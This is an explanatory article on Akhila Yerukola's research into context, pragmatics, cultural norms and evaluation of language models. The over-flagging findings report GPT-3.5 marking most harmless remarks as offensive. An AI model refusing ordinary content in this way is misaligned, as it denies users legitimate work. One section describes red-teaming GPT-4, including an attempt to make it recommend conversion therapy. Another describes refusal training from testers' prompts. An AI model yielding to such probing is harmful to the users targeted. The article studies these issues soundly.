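# Akhila Yerukola's research on social norms, cultural context and safety in language models

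## Yerukola's career, early research and part in testing GPT-4

Akhila Yerukola is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the use of computers to process human language. She studies language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Her CV lists two main interests, "ambiguous and pragmatic language understanding" and the adaptation of models across cultures. She has written nearly all her papers with others, and most of those since 2023 with Maarten Sap, her doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

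Pragmatics is the study of how meaning depends on speaker, listener and situation as well as on the words. "It's cold in here" is probably a request if a guest says it beside an open window, and a plain report if an engineer says it while checking a cold store. The context of an utterance or act is whatever surrounds it and changes its meaning, such as earlier text, the people involved, the setting or the country. Yerukola's work on culture focuses on social norms, the expectations that members of a group share about how to behave in a situation, such as whether to take off one's shoes at the door. To test how well models handle context and norms, she and her co-authors often build benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases with agreed answers that let researchers compare models.

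### Education and career

Yerukola studied for her undergraduate degree in computer science and engineering at the National Institute of Technology in Trichy, Tamil Nadu, India, from 2012 to 2016. She then spent a year as a software engineer at Microsoft in Hyderabad, where she built a model that detects sentiment in text. From 2017 to 2019 she studied for a master's degree at Stanford. During that time she also spent a summer at IBM Watson and held a research post under the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning.

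From August 2019 to June 2022, Yerukola worked at Samsung Research America in California, mostly on Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. She reports that one system she delivered there, which identifies the kind of service a spoken request calls for, made half as many errors as the version Samsung had been using. For a year of that time, she also worked with Yejin Choi at the University of Washington on a way to evaluate machine-written stories through questions that need common sense.

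According to Sap, Yerukola became his doctoral student in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute in September 2022. He still lists her as a PhD student on a version of his homepage that includes news from August 2025, and rankdblp's publication list, *Akhila Yerukola*, includes a 2026 conference paper by the two of them and three colleagues. The abstracts on her ACL Anthology author page, *Akhila Yerukola*, show that her doctoral work began with using surrounding text and understanding a speaker's intention, then moved to the norms of different countries and the gestures that cause offence in them. Two earlier papers, one from Stanford and one from Samsung, also dealt with context and intent, but in much narrower senses.

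### Storytelling and the choice of the next word

In 2019 researchers did not know whether a general model trained on a large amount of web text would write better stories than a model built for storytelling. Yerukola and her co-authors Abigail See, Aneesh Pappu, Rohun Saxena and Manning compared one of each in *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019).

The specialist was the Fusion Model, then among the best systems for generating stories. Its designers had trained one network on the task, frozen it, and trained a second network with access to the first one's internal states, hoping the stories would stay closer to their prompts. They used WritingPrompts, a collection of 303,358 prompts and stories from a Reddit forum. The generalist was GPT2-117, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. It had 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),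 while the Fusion Model had 255 million. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text, about 45 times the Fusion Model's training data. The team then trained it further on WritingPrompts so that it would answer a prompt with a story.

Context, in this study, meant the prompt and the story so far. To measure how much the prompt mattered to each model, the team took 1,000 human-written stories and computed the probability of each story under ten prompts, the true one and nine drawn at random. A model scored a hit when it gave the story its highest probability under the true prompt. GPT2-117 scored 80.16%, the Fusion Model 39.8%, and chance would give 10%. This is a large gap, and an awkward one for the specialist, whose whole design aimed at relevance to the prompt. (The Fusion Model's designers had reported only 16.3% for it on this test; they suggested that changes in their code might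 explain the difference.)

The evidence on the order of events is weaker. The team took the first 15 sentences of each story and made 14 copies, each with one pair of neighbouring sentences swapped. They counted an error whenever a model gave any copy a higher probability than the original. GPT2-117 erred on 2.17% of stories, more than a third below the Fusion Model's 3.44%, but both models were close to perfect. Random guessing would err 93.33% of the time.

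Greater sensitivity to context also had a cost. On some settings GPT2-117 copied words from the prompt far more often than human writers did.

Those settings concern decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A decoding algorithm then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for a whole sequence of high probability. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, divides each one's probability by their sum so that the probabilities add up to one, and draws a token at random from the result. It is the same as greedy decoding when k = 1, and it samples from the model's full distribution when k equals the size of the vocabulary.

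See and colleagues generated 1,000 stories of 150 words from each model at each of several values of k. At low k, both models were very repetitive. The number of different words in a story, divided by its total number of words, was 60.0% for human stories and 42.4% for the Fusion Model at k = 10. GPT2-117 did only slightly better than the Fusion Model at most values of k. At k = 2, it produced the sentence "I've always been a strong man" twice in a row. As the text repeats, the model assigns the next token a higher and higher probability, whereas human prose continues to include improbable words. A low-k decoder therefore becomes less and less likely to break out of the loop.

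The evidence suggests that the repetition came mainly from decoding rather than a lack of training data. At equal k, 45 times as much data hardly helped. Both models also came close to the human rate of repetition once k approached the full vocabulary, which means that they had learned roughly how often people repeat words. See and colleagues concluded that more training data alone was unlikely to cure the problem. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of data, since their architectures also differ, but changing k within a single model does isolate the effect of decoding, which was large.

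Raising k helped only partly. The high-k stories were fluent but often made no sense, and the authors thought that progress would require better reasoning, knowledge and planning. They also noted that they had used only the smallest GPT-2 model and no human judges. The study therefore supports claims about measurable properties of text, such as relevance and variety, but does not show which stories readers would prefer.

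### Rephrasing requests to a voice assistant

When a company adds a function to a voice assistant, developers have few real requests to train the system on because nobody has used the function yet. At Samsung, Yerukola, Bretan and Jin addressed this shortage in *Data Augmentation for Voice-Assistant NLU using BERT-based Interchangeable Rephrase* (2021) by generating new training examples from existing ones. Each new request had to differ in wording from the original but keep its domain (such as recipes, weather or email) and its intent (such as deleting emails).

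Their method adapts BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on either side. Ordinary BERT fills each gap with one token, so it cannot easily replace a phrase with a longer or shorter one. To make this possible, the team used byte pair encoding, which repeatedly merges units that often occur together. They applied it to whole words, so a frequent phrase such as "how do I make" became a single token, and they kept the merged phrases that occurred more than 100 times. Standard BERT has no such tokens, so they trained a smaller model of the same kind from scratch on roughly 500,000 requests from users in the United States. When the token "how do I make" is hidden in a question about pizza, the model can fill the gap with "teach me to make".

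The trouble is that "turn on" and "turn off" also fit the same gap. A further round of training therefore included the intent of the request and pairs of wrong answers. It rewarded the model for raising

P(R | Q) = exp(sim(Q, R)) / Σ exp(sim(Q, d)),

where Q represents the correct token, R is the model's output, and the sum runs over three vectors d: R itself and two taken from the wrong answers. The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. Raising P moves the output towards the correct token and keeps it apart from the wrong ones.

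The test data covered 63 functions of the assistant, some with as few as nine example requests from developers. The team generated one rephrase for each of 36,950 training requests, trained a classifier on the originals and rephrases, and tested it on 56,820 separate requests from user trials and crowdsourcing. They repeated this with eight other ways of making new examples, including translation into French and back, a published database of paraphrases, and EDA, which swaps, inserts and replaces words at random.

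| Source of extra training examples | Accuracy in identifying the domain |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Paraphrase database | 87.6% |
| Translation into French and back | 88.8% |
| EDA | 89.2% |
| BERT-based rephrasing | 90.6% |

The new method removed about 46% of the errors that the classifier made without extra data. It did slightly better than EDA on requests collected from users, which are the better guide to how an assistant would perform. On requests held back from the developers' own examples, EDA scored 99.0% and the new method 97.4%.

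Given "barbershop near me", one of the weaker methods, a generative model, returned "send an email to tony". The BERT-based method returned "barbershop close to my current location", which is stiff but correct.

For intent, the team tested five functions. Their method gave the best result on four, and back-translation did best on television settings. Yerukola and colleagues report an average error reduction of 43.4%, but this figure depends heavily on the weather function, where mistakes fell from about nine to one in a test of 313 requests. In a study, 88 participants rated the naturalness of the method's rephrases at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for requests written by humans and 3.1 for the paraphrase database. Participants correctly picked the request that matched a given intent 78.6% of the time for the new method and 84.5% for the human wording.

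In this system, intent was a label from a list that developers had written in advance. That suits an assistant that can only do a fixed number of things, but it leaves out most of what people mean by intention, such as irony, hints and politeness.

### The GPT-4 red team

Yerukola is also named in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the risks of the model the company released in March 2023. OpenAI looked for the model's flaws through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. It began recruiting outside experts for this work in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields including fairness, disinformation, chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model, both before and while OpenAI added safety measures.

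In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks 41 "expert adversarial testers and red teamers" by name, including Yerukola, Sap and two of his other doctoral students, Jimin Mun and Xuhui Zhou, with whom she has published. OpenAI adds that taking part "is not an endorsement" of its deployment plans or policies. The credit shows that Yerukola helped to test early models, but OpenAI does not state there what each person tried or found. It therefore doesn't show whether her testing in 2022 covered culture, which became an interest of hers later.

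*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), an article in the *Financial Times*, drew on interviews with more than a dozen testers. They had each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most were paid about $100 an hour. Sap told Murgia that he had looked at how the model portrayed different genders and had tried hard to make it recommend conversion therapy to him, which it resisted. He thought OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Sap was describing his own sessions, and the newspaper does not list Yerukola among its interviewees.

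OpenAI acknowledged that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and that this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values.

The make-up of the group mattered beyond testing because OpenAI used some of the testers' prompts in training. To teach GPT-4 when to refuse, OpenAI used a second copy of the model to grade replies. The grader compared each reply with written rules and classified it as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive one or disallowed content. Training then rewarded the replies that OpenAI wanted. The prompts came from several sources, including red teamers, so one tester's idea of a dangerous request could help shape what the finished model would refuse.

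OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that it had designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and "with a US-centric point of view". Most of the training data was in English too. The company expected errors as a result, such as classing text as hateful when it might not be hateful in another culture or language. Context can also change whether a sentence is harmful within English. OpenAI observed that "I will kill you" is a bad thing for a children's chatbot to produce but may be acceptable in a novel. Even so, its assessment of harmful content set aside the context of use and concentrated on material that could do harm anywhere.

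Two testers gave Murgia examples from outside the Western mainstream. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said the model had at one point "acted like a white person talking to me". These are impressions, not counts, but they fit the weaknesses that OpenAI had acknowledged.

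OpenAI has since used a wider range of testers. For GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to the *GPT-4o system card*. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI names cultural nuances among the real-world factors that testing should help it understand.

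## Context and intended meaning in language

When Yerukola began her PhD, most systems for rewriting text or detecting abuse worked on one sentence at a time. Her first papers at Carnegie Mellon dealt with what such systems miss. A model may lack the preceding text, or it may not know who is speaking to whom, and where. Even with all of this information, it may fail to work out what the speaker means. More information can help when context is missing, but it does little when the model can't use what it already has.

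### The text before a sentence

In one example, someone proposed meeting on Friday morning, and the other person replied that this was no good at all and that it would have to be another time. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had to make this reply more positive. Given only the reply, it wrote "That's great for me. Let's plan for another time," which contradicts itself. Given the proposal as well, it wrote less cheerfully that Friday morning didn't work but that they should plan for another time.

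The example comes from *Don't Take This Out of Context!* by Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues (2023). They collected 7,400 passages from Reddit threads, news stories, blogs, reviews and other sources, and had GPT-3.5 and an open model, GPT-NeoX, rewrite sentences to change their formality, shift their sentiment or make them less toxic. Context meant the previous turn of a conversation or the previous three sentences of a document. Each model wrote one version with the true context, one with none and one with a randomly chosen context, to test whether the right context mattered or any extra text would do.

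Crowdworkers then compared 290 pairs of rewrites with the preceding text in view, judging naturalness and fit. For toxicity, they preferred the rewrites made with context about 50% of the time and those made without it about 20%, and called the rest ties. For formality, the figures were roughly 50% and 30%. For sentiment, they were 35% and 30%, a difference that was not significant even at the study's lenient threshold (p < 0.1). The sentiment task may be badly defined, since turning a complaint into praise changes its meaning.

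People can't read every output of every system, so researchers rely on automatic scores. The usual ones compare a rewrite with the original sentence, by shared words or by similarity of meaning, and so they favour rewrites that change little. Yerukola and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked rewrites in the order that people did, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Individual sentence-level scores came out between 0 and 0.3. The team's own metric, CtxSimFit, adds a term for context:

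CtxSimFit = α × BERTScore(S, X) + (1 − α) × NSP(C, X)

Here S is the original sentence, X the rewrite and C the preceding text. BERTScore measures how close S and X are in meaning, using the vectors that BERT assigns to their words. NSP, short for next sentence prediction, is BERT's estimate of the probability that X follows C. The weight α balances the two, and the team set it to 0.5.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of α. Rewrite A is similar to the original (BERTScore 0.94) but follows awkwardly from the preceding text (NSP 0.70). Rewrite B is less similar (0.88) but follows well (0.96). At α = 0.5, B scores higher, with 0.92 to A's 0.82. At α = 0.9, context has little weight and A scores higher, with 0.92 to B's 0.89.

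CtxSimFit's correlations with human judgements were between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of this agreement is expected, because the judges rated how well each rewrite fitted its context and half of the metric measures that fit. For formality, the correlation was 0.71 at α = 0.4, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.57 at 0.6. A weighted average changes smoothly, so jumps of this size probably reflect a small sample, and the headline figure comes from the value of α where the correlation peaks. The evidence against the old scores is stronger. When the team put the preceding text in front of the original sentence and recalculated them, the average correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.6 for scores based on shared words and from 0.23 to 0.56 for those based on meaning.

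### Who is speaking, and to whom

Readers often can't tell from the preceding text whether "your English is very good" is an insult. A language teacher can say it to a student as a plain compliment. A white man who says it to a non-white colleague may imply that non-white people are not native speakers, whatever he intended. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which Yerukola co-wrote, proposes a way to record such differences.

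A COBRA frame contains a statement, three facts about its context (the situation, the speaker and the listener) and seven short explanations. These cover the speaker's intent, the group the statement is about, the power difference, the implied meaning, the likely emotional reaction, the longer-term effect on what the listener thinks or does, and the type of offence, if any. Because intent and implication have separate fields, a frame can describe a remark that the speaker meant kindly but that still hurts.

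The team started from ToxiGen, a collection of subtly toxic statements generated by the language model GPT-3. GPT-3.5 then invented up to three plausible contexts for each statement and wrote the explanations. This gave about 33,000 frames covering 11,648 different statements, although the paper's abstract describes them as 33,000 statements. In samples that people checked, at least two of three annotators found 92% of the contexts plausible and 97% of the explanations likely.

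Zhou and colleagues used the frames to train CHARM, a model that generates the seven explanations from a statement and its context. In their hardest test, a model had to classify a remark as offensive or harmless in a given context. The test used remarks that people had reported as microaggressions, which are small and often unintended slights. GPT-3.5 wrote one offensive and one harmless context for each remark, and the team kept 172 remarks on which all three annotators agreed.

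| Model | Accuracy | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CHARM (3 billion parameters), no context | 50.0% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, with context | 55.2% | 89% |
| CHARM (3 billion parameters), with context | 66.5% | 66% |
| CHARM (11 billion parameters), with context | 71.4% | 54% |

The right-hand column is derived from the accuracy and recall that Zhou and colleagues report. Recall is the share of offensive cases that a model caught.

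The abstract reports a "29% accuracy drop" when models aren't given context. This is apparently a relative fall, since the widest gap in these results, from 71.4% to 50.0%, is 21 percentage points, or 30% of the higher figure. The 50% is also less informative than it looks, because a model without the context gives the same answer to both versions of a remark and so must get exactly one right.

GPT-3.5 did barely better than a system that calls everything toxic, even though it had the contexts and had written them itself. In one example, a professor told a student "Wow! You're so articulate!!", and GPT-3.5 inferred a slight against people of colour, though the context didn't mention anyone's race. Training on the frames reduced this over-flagging, or marking of harmless content as offensive, but even the largest CHARM model flagged more than half of the harmless cases.

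Nearly all of this material is machine-generated. The team worked only in English and from what it called a US-centric perspective, so a frame records how a remark would probably come across in the United States.

### What the speaker means

"Is the Pope Catholic?" is a way of saying "obviously", and someone who answers "yes, he is" has taken the question literally. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) tested whether models make this kind of mistake with non-literal utterances, whose intended meaning differs from their literal one.

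Earlier tests had mostly asked a model to pick the speaker's meaning from a list, which lets the model compare the options and shows it what an answer looks like. People talking to a chatbot get replies, so the team scored the model's replies instead.

They took 85 short scenes from an existing test set. Twenty contained indirect speech, such as "Can you pass the salt?", 25 contained irony, and 20 contained metaphor. In the other 20, a speaker broke one of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, rules people normally follow in conversation, such as staying relevant. For instance, one character remarks on the pleasant weather to change the subject from a bad date.

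In one scene Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read this summer, and Kelly talks of a million. GPT-4 wrote two alternative versions. In one, Kelly states plainly that she wants to read a lot, and Annie answers. In the other, Kelly states that she has compiled a list of one million books, and Annie answers that. The model under test then wrote its own answer to Kelly's original remark. It passed if

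sim(R, T) > sim(R, L),

where R is the model's reply, T is Annie's answer to the true meaning, L is her answer to the literal one, and sim is similarity in the context of the scene. GPT-4 made this comparison too. To check it, nine students judged replies from one of the models, Mistral-Instruct. Two students agreed with each other 80% of the time on average, and GPT-4 agreed with a student 77% of the time.

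The team tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three Llama 2 chat models, Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr. Without help, the models averaged 50–55%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on indirect speech and worse than chance on remarks that broke maxims, although they could often pick the right meaning of those remarks from a list.

The researchers then tried various kinds of help. Mistral-Instruct reached 60% when it first wrote out an interpretation of the speaker's meaning, a form of step-by-step reasoning, and 75% when the prompt included the true intention and the type of figure of speech.

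Mistral-Instruct lost roughly 15 points, the gap between those figures, by failing to work out the intention itself. The remaining 25 are more surprising, because the model had the speaker's meaning in the prompt and its reply still failed. Yerukola and colleagues interpret this as a separate weakness in using a known intention. They are probably partly right, but the judge's verdicts differ from those of individual humans on nearly a quarter of replies, so it will fail some good ones. The sample is also small, so 15 points is about 13 scenes.

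A more basic objection is that the paper may count reasonable replies as mistakes. Its example treats telling Kelly that this is "quite an ambitious reading list" as a literal misreading, but a friend might well say exactly that to play along with the exaggeration. The prompt told models to avoid non-literal language, which rules out many natural responses to a joke, and the scoring put every reply into one of two categories, even if it fitted neither. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers and judged the replies, so any peculiarity in its idea of a good reply would affect the test twice.

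The decision to score models' replies has held up better than the resulting scores. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared how well 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged language and how well they produced it. For example, a model asked the age of the current king of France should point out that there isn't one. Many models recognised good answers of this sort more reliably than they gave them, and a model's correct judgement on an item poorly predicted whether it would answer that item correctly. However, only three older models were tested on questions like the king of France one, and the other two tasks tested production only by having models fill in one missing word.

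### Scores on newer models

The 2024 scores are now out of date. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions on closely related scenes in English. Gemini-3.5-Flash, a Google model, got 97–98% right on indirect speech, irony, broken maxims and metaphor. Llama-3-8B, which is much closer in size and age to the models in the Pope study, got between 43% and 75%. These results show that working out the intention, at least in short written scenes, is no longer the obstacle it was, though they don't show how Gemini would reply to Kelly, because the models only chose answers from a list. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still places models well below humans on such tasks, but its evidence is a 2024 benchmark.

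Messier material is harder for models. On dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, Gemini scored 95% on irony, 87% on maxims and 78% on choosing the punchline of a joke. Cao and colleagues also found that models chose literal readings of conversation more often than people did. Literal readings made up a smaller share of a model's errors when it was asked to think about the speaker's state of mind, but a slightly larger share when it was asked to use general step-by-step reasoning. That fits the small gain found in 2024 from spelling out intentions. Prompts can help more if they explain how implied meaning works. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), a prompt that set out Grice's theory raised one model's accuracy on irony from 55% to 73%, compared with 66% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

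Language models have more trouble interpreting replies without words. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) compared indirect verbal answers with answers that consisted only of non-verbal behaviour, described in text. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.96 on the verbal answers and 0.73 on the non-verbal ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.94 and 0.54. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

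### A shared past

In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models consider the history between people who know each other well when interpreting their remarks. For example, a mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" may be expressing grief or trying to control her, depending on their history.

They used GPT-4 to simulate 5,772 conversations between friends, relatives and partners. Most of these people would be hard to record in a real quarrel without invading their privacy. Each conversation came with two backstories, one that made a chosen character look better and one that made them look worse. For 120 of the conversations, 91 participants read one backstory and rated every turn. Participants who had read the negative backstory had much less sympathy for the character (an effect of 0.92 standard deviations)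 and rated the character as a more problematic communicator (0.55).

Three models then rated how problematic each turn was. They were given the turn alone, with the whole conversation, or with both the conversation and the backstory. The table gives their F1 scores for the negative backstories. F1 falls with missed cases and false alarms, and reaches 100 when a model's ratings agree perfectly with the human ratings.

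| Model | Turn alone | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

The conversation helped every model. The negative backstory helped GPT-4o a little but made the other two worse than with the turn alone. Positive backstories did not significantly help any of them.

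Shen and colleagues conclude that models struggle to make meaningful use of relationship history, and suggest that some may take a troubled past as an excuse for harmful speech. But in their own error analysis, Llama and Gemini rated a character's turns as more problematic than people did when given a negative backstory. These two models seem to have used the history but overreacted to it. The scores are also uncertain because the two people who rated each turn agreed only moderately, which limits how closely any model can match their ratings. The models also tended to overestimate how good a remark would make the listener feel, which would be a serious fault in a tool for mediating arguments.

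Yerukola's more recent co-written papers study similar problems in practical systems. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, found that systems that look up documents before answering do worse when a question's politeness, formality, readability or grammar varies, and that larger models don't consistently fix this. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, gave coding agents incomplete instructions and a simulated user who had the missing details. The agents rarely asked the user questions unless the prompt told them to, although asking improved their results by up to 74%.

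## Judging behaviour by the norms of different countries

In many places, it is polite for a guest to eat everything on the plate. In Egypt it may be better to leave a little, to show that there was plenty. The country is part of the context of an act, just as the speaker and listener are part of the context of a remark.

Cultural adaptability is a model's ability to adjust its judgement of behaviour to the norms of the relevant culture. It requires more than knowing facts about that culture. A model may answer correctly that people in India avoid eating with the left hand, yet find nothing wrong when a guest in a story set there eats with the left hand. Adaptability also differs from holding a culture's values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) defines cultural alignment as reproducing the distribution of values in a population, so a model aligned with Egypt would answer survey questions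 in the same proportions as Egyptians. An adaptable model only has to judge by Egyptian norms when the behaviour occurs in an Egyptian context.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola et al., 2025) proposes a way to test this ability and tries it out on NormAd-Eti, a dataset of etiquette cases built for the purpose. Abhinav Rao and Yerukola are equal first authors of the paper, which was first posted in 2024.

### From an etiquette guide to test cases

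The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with community members and checked by community experts, religious leaders and academics. The team took the atlas's etiquette sections for 75 countries and sorted them into basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gifts.

GPT-4 Turbo then turned the norms into short stories that name no country. For each country and topic, it wrote three stories in which a character follows a norm, three in which a character breaks one, and three neutral ones to which the accompanying norm doesn't apply. The norms for the neutral stories came from a different region of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to surveys about values. For each story, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote out the norm as a general rule and gave a broader value behind it.

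GPT-4 checked whether each story fitted its rule, and the team regenerated those that failed, repeating the process three times. They discarded 93 of the resulting 2,726 stories because the rule didn't match the Atlas or the value didn't match the rule, which left 2,633. Three crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India then checked each item in a sample of 300. The majority agreed with the label (acceptable, unacceptable or neutral) for 87% of the sample. Some labels are therefore doubtful, and a model may be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

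In one story, Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's house and empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The question is whether this was acceptable, and the right answer is no. A model must answer yes, no or neither, with one of three levels of help:

- **Country:** The model learns only that the country is Egypt. It has to know the Egyptian norm and notice that it applies.
- **Country and value:** The model also learns that the value at stake is respect and appreciation for the host's effort. This is meant to be easier, but here the value alone is misleading, because Michael is trying to show appreciation. The model still needs to know how Egyptians show it.
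- **Norm:** The model reads that leaving a small amount of food signifies abundance and shows appreciation. It gets no country name and needs no knowledge of Egypt, since it only has to compare the story with the rule.

### Scores, and the comparison with people

The team tested models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral and GPT families. The table shows some of their results alongside those for two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer results come from *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), which used a corrected version of the dataset with 2,615 stories.

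| | Norm | Country and value | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 71% | 47% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82% | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| People | 96% | 92% | not tested |

According to the abstract of the NormAd paper, the best model scores below 82% when given the norm and below 60% when given the country and value. These figures match the results for Mistral but not for the GPT models. Rao and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage because it generated the data. This could explain why the abstract leaves out GPT-4's results, but not why it also leaves out GPT-3.5's.

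The comparison with people is fair at the norm level, where nobody needs local knowledge. Two Indian graduate students labelled 480 stories from around the world and got 95.6% right. For the country and value levels, the team recruited three students each from India, China and South Korea and used 12 stories per country. The human score of 91.6% is thus 33 correct majority votes out of 36. It shows that people can do the task for their own culture, but the models had to do it for 75 countries, which few people could do. Rao and colleagues say they don't expect humans to do well across so many cultures from the country name alone.

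A more direct measure of adaptability is how much a model's score changes as it is given more context. Averaged over the three types of story, GPT-4 scored 44% with no added context, 49% when given the country, 60% when given the country and value, and 87% when given the norm. Stating the norm helped far more than stating the speaker's intention did in the Pope study.

The models also judged acceptable behaviour more accurately than unacceptable behaviour. When told only the country, five of the better models averaged 75% on stories where a character followed a norm and 43% on stories where a character broke one. Rao and colleagues suspect a bias towards agreement. However, some acceptable stories can be judged correctly without adapting to the country. In one, Alice passes a plate with her right hand, as Indian etiquette recommends, but hardly anyone anywhere would object to that. A model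 that applied the same manners everywhere would judge Alice correctly but misjudge Michael. When the models were given the norm, they averaged 94% on acceptable behaviour and 85% on unacceptable behaviour. This reduced the gap from 32 points to 9, so missing knowledge probably accounts for most of it.

The comparison between regions has a similar problem. The best models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from the "African-Islamic" group, which includes Saudi Arabia, while weak models did badly on both. The abstract describes this as stronger adaptability to English-centric cultures than to those of the Global South, but a model could also do well on American stories without adapting, by applying American manners everywhere.

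### Newer models

GPT-5.6 Luna appears hardly better than the models of 2024 when given only the country. Singh and colleagues found that much of the problem comes from the neutral stories. In one, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving. The correct answer is "neither" because the accompanying rule, about dressing neatly, is irrelevant. But a model given only the word "Peru" has no way to tell that the story should be judged against that rule.

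About 30% of the stories are neutral, so a model that never answered "neither" could score at most 70%. Gemini scored 65%, close to that limit. Singh and colleagues' figures imply that, from the country name alone, Gemini correctly classified about 94% of the acceptable and unacceptable stories, and GPT-5.6 Luna about 80%. The country scores in the original paper therefore probably also understated the models' knowledge of norms.

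This defence is weaker when a model is also given the value, since the students recognised about 92% of neutral stories at that level and Gemini only 15%. However, the prompt does not define "neither". After Singh and colleagues defined it, the two large models recognised about 87% of neutral stories when given the norm, but accuracy on the other stories fell by 13 points across all seven models in the audit.

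An earlier result is hard to reconcile with theirs. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, left out the neutral stories and found that GPT-5 scored 59% when the country wasn't given and 54% when it was, worse than the small Llama-3-8B. They suggest that heavy training pushes large models towards Western defaults. But in the 2026 audit even Mistral-7B got nearly 80% of such stories right, so a difference in prompts or scoring seems a more likely explanation. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that trivial changes in format often shift models' answers by more than the differences between real cultures.

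*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) introduces CultureLens, a larger test built from the same Cultural Atlas, with 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. When told the country, three open models chose the better of two actions 76–87% of the time. When they gave advice in their own words, it fitted the documented norm only 58–75% of the time. When the country wasn't named, their advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22–26 points better than those of the rest. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7–9 points, which suggests that much of it comes from the models' defaults.

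Arif and colleagues also gave models false norms, such as the claim that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly. The models then chose the right action only 29–44% of the time, less often than by guessing. To test whether the correct norm was still available to Llama-3.1-8B, they prevented it from using the words of the false norm while it composed its answer. The share of fitting advice rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt contained no norm, so the model still had the knowledge but had followed the prompt instead. A high score on NormAd's norm level may therefore reflect a tendency to follow whatever rule the prompt contains, which is desirable when the rule is the user's own preference but not when it is a false claim about Thailand.

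*Cultural Compass* (2026) found that Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o all broke norms from NormAd in open conversation, and did so less often for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea.

One remedy is to work out the relevant norms before answering. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write down these norms, partly on material derived from NormAd, and passed them to a second model that answered the user. On a separate benchmark, the share of answers that reflected a reference norm rose from 52% to 77%. Most of the gain came from splitting the task between two models, since the share had already reached 73% before the norm-writing model was trained for the task.

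All these tests treat behaviour as either right or wrong, but people disapprove by degrees. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as laughing or kissing in various places. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real differences between societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

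The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary acts such as talking. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. The survey relied heavily on students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates. These results qualify Gemini's 94%, because a model can identify which acts break a country's etiquette and still estimate poorly how much societies differ.

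### Countries, etiquette and disagreement

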